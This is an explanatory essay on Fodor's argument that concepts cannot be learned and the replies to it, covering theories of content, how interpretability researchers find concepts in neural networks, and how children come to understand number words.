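# Can Learners Acquire New Concepts, and Does It Matter for AI Alignment?

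## What is a concept, and when does one count as new?

A concept is an internal representation that picks out a kind, a property or a relation, and that a thinker can use in many thoughts. Somebody who has the concept DOG can recognise a dog, wonder whether dogs dream, and decide whether to own one. (Capitals mark the concept, not the word or the animal.) Adults seem to have far more concepts than infants, and the natural explanation is that they learned them. From 1975 onwards, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this explanation fails, because a learner can only test an idea that it can already express. Psychologists, philosophers and people who build learning programs have been responding to his argument ever since.

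The question arises for artificial intelligence because people state goals and warnings in their own concepts. If a trained system divides up the world differently, an instruction may cover different cases for the system than for the person who wrote it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines each have concepts the other lacks.

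Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) describes two rival views, that a concept is an ability (such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them) and that it is an abstract object (roughly the meaning of a word). The philosopher Christopher Peacocke prefers abstract objects partly because there may be concepts that humans will never acquire, and it sounds absurd to speak of mental representations that are in nobody's mind. Defenders of representations reply that a type of representation can exist before anyone has produced an instance of it, as a type of word can. Most cognitive science, and most of the debate about learning, treats concepts as representations.

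### A learner with five symbols

A learner, either a child or a program, might start with five symbols. RED and SMALL stand for properties, and AND, OR and NOT combine symbols into longer expressions. An experimenter shows the learner objects and says which of them are "daxes". The learner has to work out the rule, which is SMALL OR RED. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) use a task of this kind in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* to explain what Fodor was arguing about. Psychologists have run versions of it with human subjects since the 1950s.

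RED and SMALL are primitive concepts for this learner because it does not build them from other concepts. SMALL OR RED is a complex concept, which the learner composes from others. Different learners can have different primitive concepts. A learner that had CRIMSON, SCARLET and the other shades of red could treat RED as a complex concept composed from them.

According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in an internal code, often called Mentalese, whose symbols combine by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes Mentalese words as joining into sentences, whose meanings depend on the meanings of the words and their arrangement. A concept is then roughly a word of Mentalese. Some philosophers think instead that people reason with mental images or maps, though these are poorly suited to logic, since nobody can draw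 the negation of a map.

The learner's hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses it can consider, whether or not it has considered them yet. Here, that is every expression it can write with its five symbols. There are infinitely many, since it can always add another NOT, but most express the same rule as a shorter expression. The two properties sort objects into four groups: small red things, large red things, small things of other colours and large things of other colours. A rule either includes or excludes each group, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different rules, and AND, OR and NOT suffice to write them all. These 16 rules are the learner's expressive power, the range of contents it can express by combining its primitives.

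The experimenter now uses a rule that depends on shape, and shows the learner a small red circle, which is a dax, and a small red square, which isn't. No expression in the learner's code separates the two. Further examples won't help, because they only shift the learner's confidence among the sixteen rules it started with. With a sixth symbol, CIRCLE, there would be eight groups and 256 rules. The central question in Fodor's argument is where such a symbol could come from.

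Memory also limits which concepts a learner can form. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. With that limit, the dax learner could not form the rule "red or small but not both", which takes eight symbols: (RED OR SMALL) AND NOT (RED AND SMALL). But if it stored RED OR SMALL as one new symbol, EITHER, and RED AND SMALL as another, BOTH, it could write the rule in four symbols, as EITHER AND NOT BOTH. Storing a useful combination as a single symbol, so that it can be part of larger combinations, is called chunking. Whether chunking adds expressive power depends on whether one counts the memory limit as part of the learner.

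### What gives a concept its content

So far we have just stipulated that RED is about redness. Theories of content are attempts to explain what makes a mental symbol be about one thing rather than another, and they lead to different views of what acquiring a concept would involve.

The oldest view is that a concept is a definition. BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and it applies to whatever satisfies both. If all concepts worked like that, acquiring one would mean assembling it from its parts, as the toy learner assembles SMALL OR RED. But few concepts have convincing definitions. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and after decades of trying to repair it, they still haven't agreed on a replacement. Definitions also don't explain why people judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a plum,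 and classify it as a fruit faster.

Prototype theory starts from those typicality findings, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch made famous in the 1970s. It holds that a concept encodes a set of properties, and that a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. The theory fits people's quick judgements well but fits their considered judgements badly. If surgeons altered a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, would still count it as a dog. Prototypes also combine poorly. People picture a typical pet fish as brightly coloured, though neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is. This is a serious defect in the theory because concepts have to serve as parts of larger thoughts.

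Other theorists locate a concept's content in its role in reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes a view on which having the concept VIXEN means being ready to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. The idea works best for logical words. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example that a symbol means AND if accepting both P and Q leads a thinker to accept "P AND Q", and accepting "P AND Q" leads the thinker to accept each. Role theories allow for new concepts, since a learner could introduce a blank symbol and give it content by connecting it to others. The standing objection is that if the content of VIXEN depends on everything its owner would infer with it, two people with different beliefs about foxes may not share the concept, and one person may lose it by changing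 their mind.

On causal theories, a concept gets its content from a causal link to the world. DOG is about dogs because dogs cause it to occur. Fodor came to hold a view of this kind, and also claimed that most concepts with one-word names have no internal structure. Causal theories are appealing because they allow people to be badly wrong about a thing and still think about it, but they have trouble explaining error. A fox at dusk can also cause DOG to occur, so we need a reason to say that the concept means DOG and was applied to the fox by mistake, rather than that it means DOG OR FOX and was applied correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several repairs, such as counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, and finds none that is generally accepted.

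### What stands in for a concept in a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input (a word, say, or a patch of an image). Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer turns one activation into the next. A network has no list of symbols that one could check for RED, but Rule and Piantadosi point out that Fodor's argument still extends to networks, because a network's design fixes the set of possible weight settings before training starts.

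In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. It need not have a natural human description. Researchers look in the activations for features, which are directions or other patterns that track a property of the input or the task. A direction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. For example, the sum might rise whenever a picture contains something red. Early work looked for concepts in single units of a network, but many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly look for patterns across many units.

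The usual tool for finding such a direction is a probe. A researcher collects activations from many pictures, labels each picture as showing something red or not, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well on new pictures, the property is decodable. This result still needs a check, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise. One control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the original probe's score.

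A decodable property may still play no part in what the network does. The activation may carry information left over from an earlier step that no later layer picks up, or the probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies redness. Finding out takes an intervention, which means changing the activation on purpose to see how the output changes. If h is the activation and w the direction that the probe found, a researcher can erase that direction by computing

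h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

and then check whether the network gets worse at tasks that should need the property. Alternatively, in activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the answer moves towards the one for the first input.

Probes and interventions can give very different results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do perfectly. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from a single shape's image patch. But when Huang and Chang copied a shape's activation from a two-shape image into the matching place in a one-shape image, the network's answer changed from one to two. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count from a single shape's patch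 with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch's activation between images no longer changed the answer.

That evidence comes from one small network and artificial images, with only twenty pairs of images used for the patching, but there is similar evidence of unused information in language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials on which a model gave the wrong answer but a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into parts, to compare the parts a probe uses with the parts that most affect a model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the parts the probe used seemed not to drive the model's behaviour.

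Interventions can also be inconclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that if erasing a direction changes nothing, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If erasing it does change something, the erasure may have damaged a neighbouring concept. A reasonable standard requires both kinds of evidence. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts part of a network as representing a concept only if that part becomes active for instances of the concept and removing or altering the part changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

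Lovering and Pavlick (2022) had already tried something similar in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, which turned several of Fodor's conditions on concepts into tests for image networks. Each of their 18 made-up classes combined three simple concepts, such as a ring layout, oval shapes and fuzzy edges. The networks did well on the tests of whether a simple concept keeps the same representation across classes and whether removing it leaves the others intact. They failed the causal test, in which erasing a concept should ruin only the labels that depend on it, though Lovering and Pavlick thought the networks might pass with better tools.

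Even when a feature passes every test, we still can't tell which concept it is. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, observes that where people see a plane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. As in the dog-or-fox problem, more varied examples rule out some candidates but still leave more than one.

### Four senses of "new"

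A concept may be new only in the sense that the learner did not have it before. Rule and Piantadosi's example is FIERLJEPPEN, a Dutch sport in which contestants leap onto a pole standing in a canal and try to vault as far as they can across the water. Anyone who has just read about the sport for the first time now has a rudimentary version of the concept, built from concepts they already had, such as CANAL, POLE and JUMP.

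A much stronger claim is that the learner could not have composed the concept from what it already had. CIRCLE would be new to the five-symbol learner in this sense, and Fodor held that a learner can never acquire such a concept by learning. CIRCLE is otherwise an ordinary concept, with a name, that small children grasp.

A concept can also count as new because it is unnamed, meaning that no human language has a word for it but people could learn it. SMALL OR RED is probably unnamed, and the toy learner composes it easily. A concept with no single English word may still have a name in another language, such as the Dutch "gezelligheid" (roughly, the warmth and cosiness of good company), which Hewitt and colleagues mention. The concepts people have also change over time. Freiesleben notes that SMARTPHONE was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably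 had concepts that nobody now understands.

An inexpressible concept is one that people could not grasp no matter how anyone explained it. The lack of a name does not suggest that a concept is inexpressible. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which four world-champion chess players learned concepts new to human chess, which researchers had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. An inexpressible concept also would not have to be new to the machine that had it, because the machine might have composed it from simpler ones long before anybody looked.

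Researchers have not settled whether any concepts are inexpressible. The best candidates are the patterns behind adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that seem trivial to people but cause a network to make serious errors. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will not be able to reason about these patterns. Räz would not count a pattern as a concept if people cannot comprehend it. Rule and Piantadosi argue that concepts are computations and that human minds can in principle carry out any computation. If they are right, no concept is strictly inexpressible, though some may be too big for a human memory or take longer than a human life to work through.

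## Why did Fodor argue that concepts cannot be learned?

Fodor started from a picture of learning that most psychologists of the 1970s took for granted: the learner guesses a rule, as in the dax task, and changes the guess when an example goes against it. He asked what a person must already have in order to make the guess. His basic argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about which things fall under it and testing them against examples.
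2. A learner can form a hypothesis only from concepts it already has.
3. No combination of other concepts expresses what a primitive concept expresses, so a correct hypothesis about a primitive concept has to contain that very concept.
4. Therefore, nobody can learn a primitive concept.

This is why the five-symbol learner could not work out a rule about shape. With the symbol CIRCLE, it could have used examples to confirm the hypothesis "the daxes are the circles", but it would have learned something about daxes, not the concept CIRCLE. Fodor called this belief fixation, in which a learner forms a new belief from concepts it already has.

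He published three main versions of the argument over more than thirty years, and they reach different conclusions.

### 1975: learning adds no expressive power

Fodor's main aim in *The Language of Thought* was to show that psychology needs an internal code. He also claimed that nobody can learn a language that expresses more than the one they already think in. If a new concept is complex, the learner could already express it, and if it is primitive, the learner has no hypothesis to test. Rule and Piantadosi compare the learner to a programming language such as Python, where no program written in the language can expand what the language can express.

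Fodor's argument allows that people acquire some concepts after birth. He distinguished learning a concept from merely acquiring it, which could happen through brain surgery or a lucky blow to the head. In learning, the experience has to be evidence for what the learner acquires, so somebody who acquired the concept SATURN on first seeing a swan would not have learned it. Fodor also granted that a larger memory might let people think thoughts that used to be too long for them, but he set such limits aside as theoretically uninteresting.

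### 1981: most words stand for primitive concepts

The 1975 argument is compatible with a small stock of primitive concepts, perhaps a few dozen sensory and logical ones, from which people compose all their other concepts. Many cognitive scientists believe something like this, which Margolis and Laurence (2011) call the building blocks model in *Learning Matters*. Fodor's 1981 essay *The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy* argued that the stock of primitives must be enormous.

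Fodor's evidence was that philosophers, linguists and psychologists had all tried to define word-sized concepts in terms of simpler ones, and had hardly ever succeeded except with terms introduced by definition, such as PRIME NUMBER. He reported the philosopher Gilbert Harman's remark that "it would be surprising if 'know' were definable, since nothing else is". He also argued that prototypes could not supply the missing structure, because they combine badly. On his view, if DOG and FLOSS have no parts, they are primitive, and nobody can have learned them. The same reasoning applies to CARBURETOR, which became the standard example. Rule and Piantadosi point out that it also applies to nearly all of the 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, and to the concepts of inventions that nobody has made yet.

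Newborns do not think about carburettors, so Fodor had to explain how the concept becomes available later. He proposed that it is latent in the mind until some experience triggers it, through a causal process that involves no reasoning. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf identifies two marks of triggering. The trigger may be unrelated to the concept, and the evidence or inference leading up to it makes no difference. A common example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to an object it takes for its mother. But Weiskopf notes that chicks actively search for a good match, prefer objects with something like a head and neck, and can change their attachment within a certain period, so even imprinting seems to involve some learning.

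Triggering also makes it hard to explain why people get TIGER from tigers, or from pictures and stories about them. If the link between trigger and concept can be arbitrary, a doorknob might as well have triggered GIRAFFE. Fodor later called this the doorknob/DOORKNOB problem. His solution was that part of being a doorknob is being the kind of thing that leads minds like ours to acquire DOORKNOB. That guarantees the match, but it doesn't explain what happens in the person who acquires the concept. Fodor ended the 1981 essay by admitting that its argument did not convince him.

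### 2008: nobody can learn complex concepts either

In *LOT 2*, Fodor decided that he had been too cautious. His 1981 argument depended on a disputed claim about definitions and still allowed that people could learn complex concepts. The new version doesn't need any claim about definitions, and it applies to complex concepts too. Fodor now wrote that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused".

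His example was GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. Suppose a learner has GREEN, OR and TRIANGULAR, and an experimenter wants to teach it a concept C that covers everything green or triangular. Green squares and red triangles are Cs, but red squares aren't. To learn this by testing hypotheses, the learner must at some point consider the hypothesis that the C things are the ones that are green or triangular. To test that, it has to think of each object as green or triangular, or as neither. But anyone who can think of a thing as green or triangular already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. So the learner had the concept before the first test, and learned from the examples only that C stands for it.

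Fodor had described a way around this problem in 1981. A complex concept might at first be available only for testing hypotheses, and become available to memory and general reasoning once the evidence had confirmed the hypothesis. Learning would then change what the person could think. In 2008 Fodor ruled this out by counting the ability to entertain the hypothesis as having the concept.

He had already tried out the new argument on psychologists, as the transcript of the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005) records. He suggested there that people had missed it because they thought of having a concept as a skill, usually the skill of sorting things. In Fodor's view this gets the order wrong, because people sort bachelors from other men by thinking about which ones are bachelors.

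Fodor also insisted that an unlearned concept need not be innate. In *LOT 2* he proposed that people acquire concepts in two stages. First they learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of the examples they have met. Then a brain process that involves no reasoning takes them from the stereotype to a concept that is "locked" to the property it represents. Fodor suggested thinking of this process as a system settling into an attractor, a state it reaches from any nearby starting point. A child whose stereotype of dogs is close enough to the right attractor ends up with the concept DOG.

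Margolis and Laurence reply that if all learning is hypothesis testing, a child must already be able to state a stereotype in order to learn it, so the circularity that ruled out learning concepts also rules out learning stereotypes. But if people can learn stereotypes in some other way, they may be able to learn concepts that way too. I can't see a good reply for Fodor. The proposal also has trouble explaining why many people have separate concepts of gerbils and hamsters when their stereotypes of the two are nearly the same.

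### Is all learning hypothesis testing?

Margolis and Laurence think people learn plenty of things without testing hypotheses. Someone who memorises a phone number, for example, does not guess the number and then look for evidence. They argue that people can learn some concepts without testing hypotheses too. A person who sees a black swan for the first time may form the concept BLACK SWAN immediately, and a student may acquire VALID ARGUMENT just by understanding the teacher's definition. They count both cases as learning, unlike gaining a concept through brain surgery, because perception and language comprehension have the function of picking up information and reliably produce concepts that fit it.

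Fodor replied that hypothesis testing does occur but is hidden. At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that infants form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in about sixteen innate spatial terms. ANIMAL, for instance, starts out as something that moves by itself, moves rhythmically, and responds to other things from a distance. Fodor answered that hypothesis testing was "non-negotiable". He argued that a child who divides animals into those that bark and those that don't must already have the concept BARKS, since nobody can observe something as barking without it. This is a fair point about where the child gets the materials for a new concept, but it doesn't show that the child tests a hypothesis.

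Margolis and Laurence also argue that hypothesis testing is not circular for complex concepts. They imagine a dancer who misses a class and tries to learn Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves, by watching the others. After several viewings, she knows all but one of the moves. She watches again, spots the missing move, and is now sure of the whole sequence, though she has not yet put it together in a single thought. She has all the evidence before she forms the concept, so she did not need the concept to weigh the evidence. In other cases, she might form the full concept first and check it afterwards. Learning then happens over a period of time, and acquiring the concept is one part of it.

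The best reply is in Cain's (2013) *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*. Someone may have often thought about aardvarks and about angry animals, but never about an angry aardvark. When a nature programme prompts that thought, Cain argues, the person gains no new concept, just as an English speaker does not add to the language by understanding a new sentence about hedgehogs. By the same reasoning, the dancer had the concept of the full sequence before she watched anyone perform it. Whether that is right depends on what it takes to have a concept. The 2008 argument depends on this too.

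It is harder to show that primitive concepts can be learned. Margolis and Laurence adopt Fodor's own causal theory of content for the sake of argument, and say that a child can set up the right causal link between zebras and ZEBRA by learning. The child sees some zebras, stores what they look like under a new mental symbol, and assumes that some shared hidden nature makes them look that way. If the child then finds out that one "zebra" is a painted horse, it stops applying the symbol to that animal. The symbol now tracks zebras, and the child never needed a hypothesis about what ZEBRA means.

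Fodor objected that learning a theory about zebras can cause a person to acquire the concept of a zebra without learning it. The ancient Greeks, for example, believed that stars were holes in the heavens, and it seems a fluke that such a theory enabled them to think about stars at all. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor's objection works only if every case is a fluke, and that it is not a fluke when a child acquires the concept of a zebra by looking carefully at zebras and remembering what they look like.

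A more serious difficulty, according to Cain, is that "the same kind of thing" is too vague to settle what the child's symbol means. A glass of milk is also a sample of a liquid with a certain chemical make-up. If intelligent reptiles on a planet without mammals synthesised a liquid with the same make-up, Cain says, it would not be milk, because milk, unlike water, is defined partly by where it comes from and what it is for, not just by its chemistry. Children hear a great deal about both liquids, but hardly anyone tells them what makes two samples the same stuff, so it is unclear why children in one community should all end up with the same concept. Cain still accepts that a child could in principle learn a primitive concept in this way. That is enough to defeat Fodor's claim that such learning is impossible, though how children actually do it remains an empirical question.

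Research on animals also counts against the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Susan Carey describes the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates at night and steers by the stars. Nestlings watch the sky rotate and store the pattern of stars around its centre. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later took that point for north. They learned this from their surroundings without weighing one candidate for north against another. Rule and Piantadosi object that buntings may start out with a representation of the north star and only fill in where it is. Carey herself regards what the bird acquires as closer to perception than to a concept, so the case provides less evidence about whether animals can learn concepts, in particular, without testing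 hypotheses.

### Turning a description into a concept

Weiskopf proposes that learners can acquire new primitive concepts through a mechanism he calls coining. For example, a child who sees her father shave every morning can think of THE KIND OF THING DADDY USES ON HIS FACE. She judges that this kind of thing is worth keeping track of and introduces a new mental symbol for it, RAZOR. The description determines what the symbol refers to, but it does not become part of the symbol's meaning. If her father grows a beard, the description no longer picks out razors, but RAZOR still does.

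Words may prompt children to do this. Weiskopf cites a 2002 experiment by Xu, in which nine-month-old infants saw a toy duck and a ball come out one at a time from behind a screen. The infants treated the toys as two different objects if they had heard a different word for each, but not if they had heard the same word for both or a different tone for each. The result suggests that a new word can lead an infant to set up a new category, but it can't show whether that category is primitive.

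One objection is that coining a concept adds no new content, since the child could already refer to razors by describing them. Weiskopf replies that being a razor and being what Daddy uses on his face are different properties, even when the same objects have both. Before she coined RAZOR, the child could represent the first property only by way of the second. Her expressive power has therefore grown if we measure it by the properties she can represent directly, but not if we measure it by what she can pick out, directly or indirectly.

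Coining also requires the learner to have some concepts and abilities already. The five-symbol learner could not coin CIRCLE because it cannot think "the property that these objects share". A child must be able to have such thoughts, and also needs some general notion of a kind and senses that register the relevant differences. Cain's worry about milk applies here too, since "that kind of thing" might mean razors, blades, or things that belong in the bathroom.

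In *Acquiring a New Concept Is Not Explicable-by-Content*, a 2011 commentary on Carey's work, the philosopher Nicholas Shea questions an assumption behind the whole dispute. Fodor treats learning as something like reasoning, in which the contents of the learner's earlier representations explain why the new one follows. Shea denies that psychologists must explain a new concept this way. The process of acquiring it might be orderly and depend on experience in the right way, even if the new content doesn't follow from the old.

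Fodor could agree with all of this and say that it describes acquisition without learning, as his own two-stage proposal does. Whether that response works depends largely on how one defines learning. Carey counts a change as learning if a scientist can see that the input provides evidence relevant to the change, whether or not the learner evaluates it as evidence. The bunting's case meets this definition, unlike a change caused by a blow to the head. But Shea's reply can't cover every concept, because some seem to come from the content of what people already understand. Margolis and Laurence mention PURGATORY, a concept people get by understanding sermons and books, since no living person has been there.

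### Could evolution have supplied CARBURETOR?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the conclusion instead of the premises. If the concept CARBURETOR were innate, he argued, evolution would have had to prepare human brains for carburetors long before anyone built one, and for every other way technology and culture might develop. He thought evolution obviously could not have done this.

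Rule and Piantadosi observe that this makes Fodor's conclusion look unworkable without showing where his reasoning goes wrong. Fodor's defenders can also question whether evolution needed any foresight. Margolis and Laurence borrow a comparison from the psychologist Steven Pinker: a typewriter can produce sentences that its makers never imagined. But this helps only with complex concepts, which are built by combining simpler ones. If CARBURETOR is primitive, it needs its own key, and the origin of that key still has to be explained. The remaining option is that people's brains, which evolved for other purposes, happen to dispose them to form CARBURETOR when they encounter carburettors. That fits the 2008 proposal fairly well, but it gives up most of what made the 1981 claim about innateness striking.

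### What it takes to have a concept

In *Innate and Learned*, Rey (2014) defends Fodor by separating two senses of having a concept. For Rey, a concept is manifest if a person can use it now, in thought and in action, and possessed if the person has the potential to make it manifest. He accepts that children may learn to manifest concepts, and that this increases their "functioning psychological" expressive power. But he denies that it increases their "semantic" expressive power, which depends only on what their innate resources could express. He concludes that a concept can be both innate and learned.

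Carey calls this sense of possession "unproblematic, but empty". In this sense, everyone possesses at birth every concept they will ever use, simply because they could come to use it, and even the fiercest opponent of innate ideas could agree. The bunting shows why being able to learn something should not count as already possessing it. It could learn any of a huge number of star patterns, but before it sees the sky, nothing in its mind represents any of them.

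Rey's better argument is that a learner can single out one concept from the many that fit its experience only by confirming hypotheses it could already express. For example, everything a child sees on first meeting a kangaroo fits both KANGAROO and KANGADILE, a concept that applies to kangaroos until 2040 and to crocodiles after that (a variant of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle). Carey answers that the mechanism for learning kinds has built-in limits and never produces KANGADILE, so the child doesn't need to consider it and rule it out. Psychologists can investigate what those limits are. Carey concedes that if children turn out to have an innate logic strong enough to define the whole numbers, she would have to withdraw her claim that learning to count (through the process she calls bootstrapping) adds expressive power.

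Rule and Piantadosi suggest that both sides are wrong to treat possession as all or nothing. They define it as

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information, in bits, that it takes to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information that the learner has to get from its environment in order to represent it. Their illustration uses a text in place of a concept. *The Hobbit* contains roughly 587,000 bits. A word processor with only a keyboard can display the book, but the typist has to supply nearly all of those bits, so the program hardly possesses it. Another program has the keyboard plus nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which adds one chapter. The user only has to press them in the right order. There are 19! possible orders (19 × 18 × 17 and so on down to 1), and picking one takes log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits. This program possesses almost the entire book. Yet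 both programs can display exactly the same texts, so in Rey's sense they possess the same ones.

Nobody has worked out such figures for a human concept, so this is a proposal about how to think and not yet a measurement. Still, it makes sense of the GREEN OR TRIANGULAR case. A learner that could have put the three symbols together, but had no reason to, is in a different position from one that reaches for the combination at the first hint. Examples can move a learner from the first position to the second, and Rule and Piantadosi count that as learning a concept. (On their view that minds can carry out any computation, there is no expressive power left to gain anyway.)

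### The premise that carries the weight

Fodor's argument does not need the claim that most word-sized concepts are primitive, and he dropped that claim in 2008. If a learner does state a hypothesis, it is close to a truism that stating it requires concepts. The argument therefore depends mainly on its first premise, that all learning is hypothesis testing, as Fodor told the 2005 symposium.

"Hypothesis testing" can mean two things. If it means considering alternatives and choosing between them on the evidence, the premise is false, and memorised phone numbers and the bunting are counterexamples. If it means any process in which experience determines which of the outcomes allowed by the learner's design occurs, the premise is true of probably all learning, including the training of a neural network. But then it doesn't follow that the learner already had the concept, because a possible outcome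 need not be represented anywhere until it happens. I don't think the whole argument works on any reading. The weaker claim that a learner's starting equipment limits what it can ever come to think still stands, but only a study of actual learners can show how tight that limit is.

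## Do children build number concepts they lacked before?

Counting is the most closely studied case in which children seem to gain concepts they could not express before. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but grab a handful when asked for five crackers. By age four, most can count out exactly five. Carey argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that between these ages they build a way of representing exact numbers that infants have no means of expressing. She calls this process bootstrapping and credits the idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine. If she is right, Fodor's claim that learning adds no expressive power is false for ordinary children.

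### What infants can represent

Carey's case depends on what children start with. Her list includes two systems present in infancy and a third that toddlers get from language.

One system keeps track of individual objects. An infant who watches three crackers go into a bucket holds three symbols in memory, one for each cracker. The infant can compare these with its symbols for a second bucket when choosing which bucket to crawl to. Infants can hold about three such symbols at once, and the limit later in life is three or four. Nothing in this system stands for the number three. Carey explains in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* that the number is only implicit in the rules for using the symbols, such as the rule for adding a symbol when a new object appears.

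The other infant system represents the approximate size of a set by a quantity in the brain that grows with the set, much as a longer line might stand for a bigger crowd. Rats, pigeons and newborn babies have this system, and human adults keep it. It supports comparison, addition and subtraction, but how well it distinguishes two sets depends on their ratio, not their difference. Telling 10 from 20 is about as easy as telling 5 from 10, while telling 10 from 11 is very hard. Young preschoolers can distinguish sets with ratios of about 3:4 or 4:5, but they can't tell 7 from 8.

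The third system comes with grammar. Before age two, children understand some of what "a", "some" and "all" mean, and they learn to tell singular from plural. Some languages also have grammatical forms for two or three things, but no language has one for seven.

None of these systems can express "exactly seven". The object tracker can follow only three or four objects, approximate magnitudes don't reliably distinguish seven from six or eight, and grammar provides only meanings like "some". The systems also can't add exactly one to a set of any size. Carey accepts that her account would be wrong if researchers found another number system in infants, or found that these systems are richer than she describes.

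### What two- and three-year-olds do with number words

The psychologist Karen Wynn introduced the standard test, Give-N, in the early 1990s. The version in *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* uses ten rubber ducks and a blue plate that serves as a pond. The experimenter asks the child to put one duck in the pond, then asks "Is that one duck?" and invites the child to count and check. If the child gets it right, the experimenter asks for two, and so on up to six. After a mistake, the experimenter goes back to the next smaller number.

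Children go through the same stages in the same order as they learn what number words mean. American middle-class children learn to recite the count list, and to point at things as they count, shortly after their second birthday. At first they give one duck when asked for one, and an arbitrary handful when asked for any other number. Psychologists call them one-knowers. According to Carey, it takes them another seven to nine months to become two-knowers, who still treat "three" and "six" as meaning roughly "some". They then learn "three", and some also learn "four". After that they stop learning the words one at a time and can use counting to produce a set of any size they can count to. Psychologists call these children cardinal-principle knowers because they understand that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

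In Carey's account, the stages before this change last from about age two to three and a half. *Counting, Cardinality and Conservation in Autistic Children* gives a range of about two and a half to four for typically developing children. Either way, a child can recite the number words and go through the motions of counting for well over a year without knowing what counting is for. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* illustrates this with a girl who counts three crackers correctly. When her father asks how many she has, she counts them aloud again, and when he asks for two, she hands him all three.

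A child who fails a test may still have the concept, since the child may be inattentive or may misunderstand the request. Carey herself often attributes infants' failures to poor memory or self-control, and a defender of innate number concepts could say the same of two-year-olds. She answers that children fail consistently on tasks that make quite different demands. A two-knower in Give-N is also a two-knower when estimating the size of a set, or when saying what happens to a set after one more thing joins it, so the demands of the Give-N task alone are unlikely to explain the failures.

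The order of the stages is weaker evidence about concepts. Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, point out that in every language checked, people use the word for two less often than the word for one, and the word for three less often still. Children may learn the words in order simply because they hear the smaller ones more often.

### How bootstrapping is supposed to work

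Children first learn the count list as a string of sounds in a fixed order. At this point, "one, two, three" means no more to them than "a, b, c". Carey calls such a list a placeholder structure because its symbols are related to each other but not yet to anything else.

Separately, the child uses the object tracker to give the first few number words a meaning. For "one", the child stores a lasting model of a single thing, {i}, and applies the word to any set that pairs off exactly with that model. The model for "two" is {j, k}, and "three" and "four" get their meanings the same way. This is the slow part, taking up most of the time between the ages of two and three and a half. The method can't give a meaning for "five", because the object tracker can't hold five things.

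The child now has two separate uses for the first words, one in the counting routine and one as names for small sets. Sooner or later, a child who counts three toys notices that the count stops at "three", which is also the word for that many toys. Carey thinks this coincidence prompts the child to line up the two structures. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set, and the child can check this for one to two, two to three and three to four. The child then generalises to the rest of the list:

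if a word on the list stands for n things, the next word stands for n + 1 things.

In this way, a child who can recite up to ten acquires meanings for "five" to "ten" all at once. Carey regards SEVEN as a new primitive concept because the meaning of "seven" comes from its place in the list and how the child uses the list, rather than from a definition in terms of symbols an infant has. She rejects the alternative in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012), in which a program learns to count by combining symbols it already has.

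On Carey's account, a child who has just made this generalisation has a short list of exact numbers, not the idea of number in general. About six months later, children connect the list to their approximate magnitudes, and some time after that they realise that there is no highest number. Fractions take much longer. She reports that half of the students who take the SAT, an American college admissions test, do not understand fractions and decimals.

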